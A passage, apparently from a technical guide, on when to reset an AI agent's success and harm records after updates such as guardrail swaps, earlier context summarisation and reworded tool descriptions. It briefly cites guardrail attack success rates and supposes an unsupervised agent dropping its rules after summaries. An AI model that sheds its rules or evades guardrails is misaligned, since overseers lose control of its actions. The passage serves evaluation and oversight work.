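Five of the seven changes call for at least a partial reset of the harm record, but none requires a full reset of the success record. A few hundred paired runs are usually enough to detect a noticeable drop in success, but harm is too rare for that many runs to show whether its rate has changed. Some of the five changes also alter which harms are possible or who prevents them, so the old harm rate was measured under different conditions.

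Even when there is strong evidence that a change can alter harm, it may not do so in every agent. In Mou and colleagues' tests, attack success rates were almost the same for one pair of guardrails but differed about tenfold for another. A team that resets the record after every guardrail swap will sometimes discard one that was still accurate, but it can't tell whether the record still holds until it tests the new guardrail.

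The weak entries are weak mainly because few experiments have measured those effects directly. For example, no experiment described above compares harm rates across effort levels. A team whose agent can do serious damage has good reason to reset the record after any change with a weak entry until it has its own results.

When an update changes several parts at once, the team can apply to each record the strictest response that any of the changes requires. The vendor in the first section started summarising context sooner and reworded the descriptions of two tools. The new wording could affect any run, so the team needs to retest the agent's success rate and can discount the 200 old runs until it does.

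The harm record needs more caution because the agent works overnight without supervision, and a long run might trigger several summaries that could each drop a rule. The team should reset the harm record for long runs and require approval for risky actions again. It can then give the agent explicit rules, force several summaries and check whether the agent still follows the rules. It should also check whether the reworded tools can do damage, and retest them if so.

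The team should still keep the old results after a reset. VITAL likewise preserves an earlier decision and its basis when new information overturns that decision. If the vendor withdraws the update and nothing else has changed, the team is using the old configuration again, and the 200 runs count in full.
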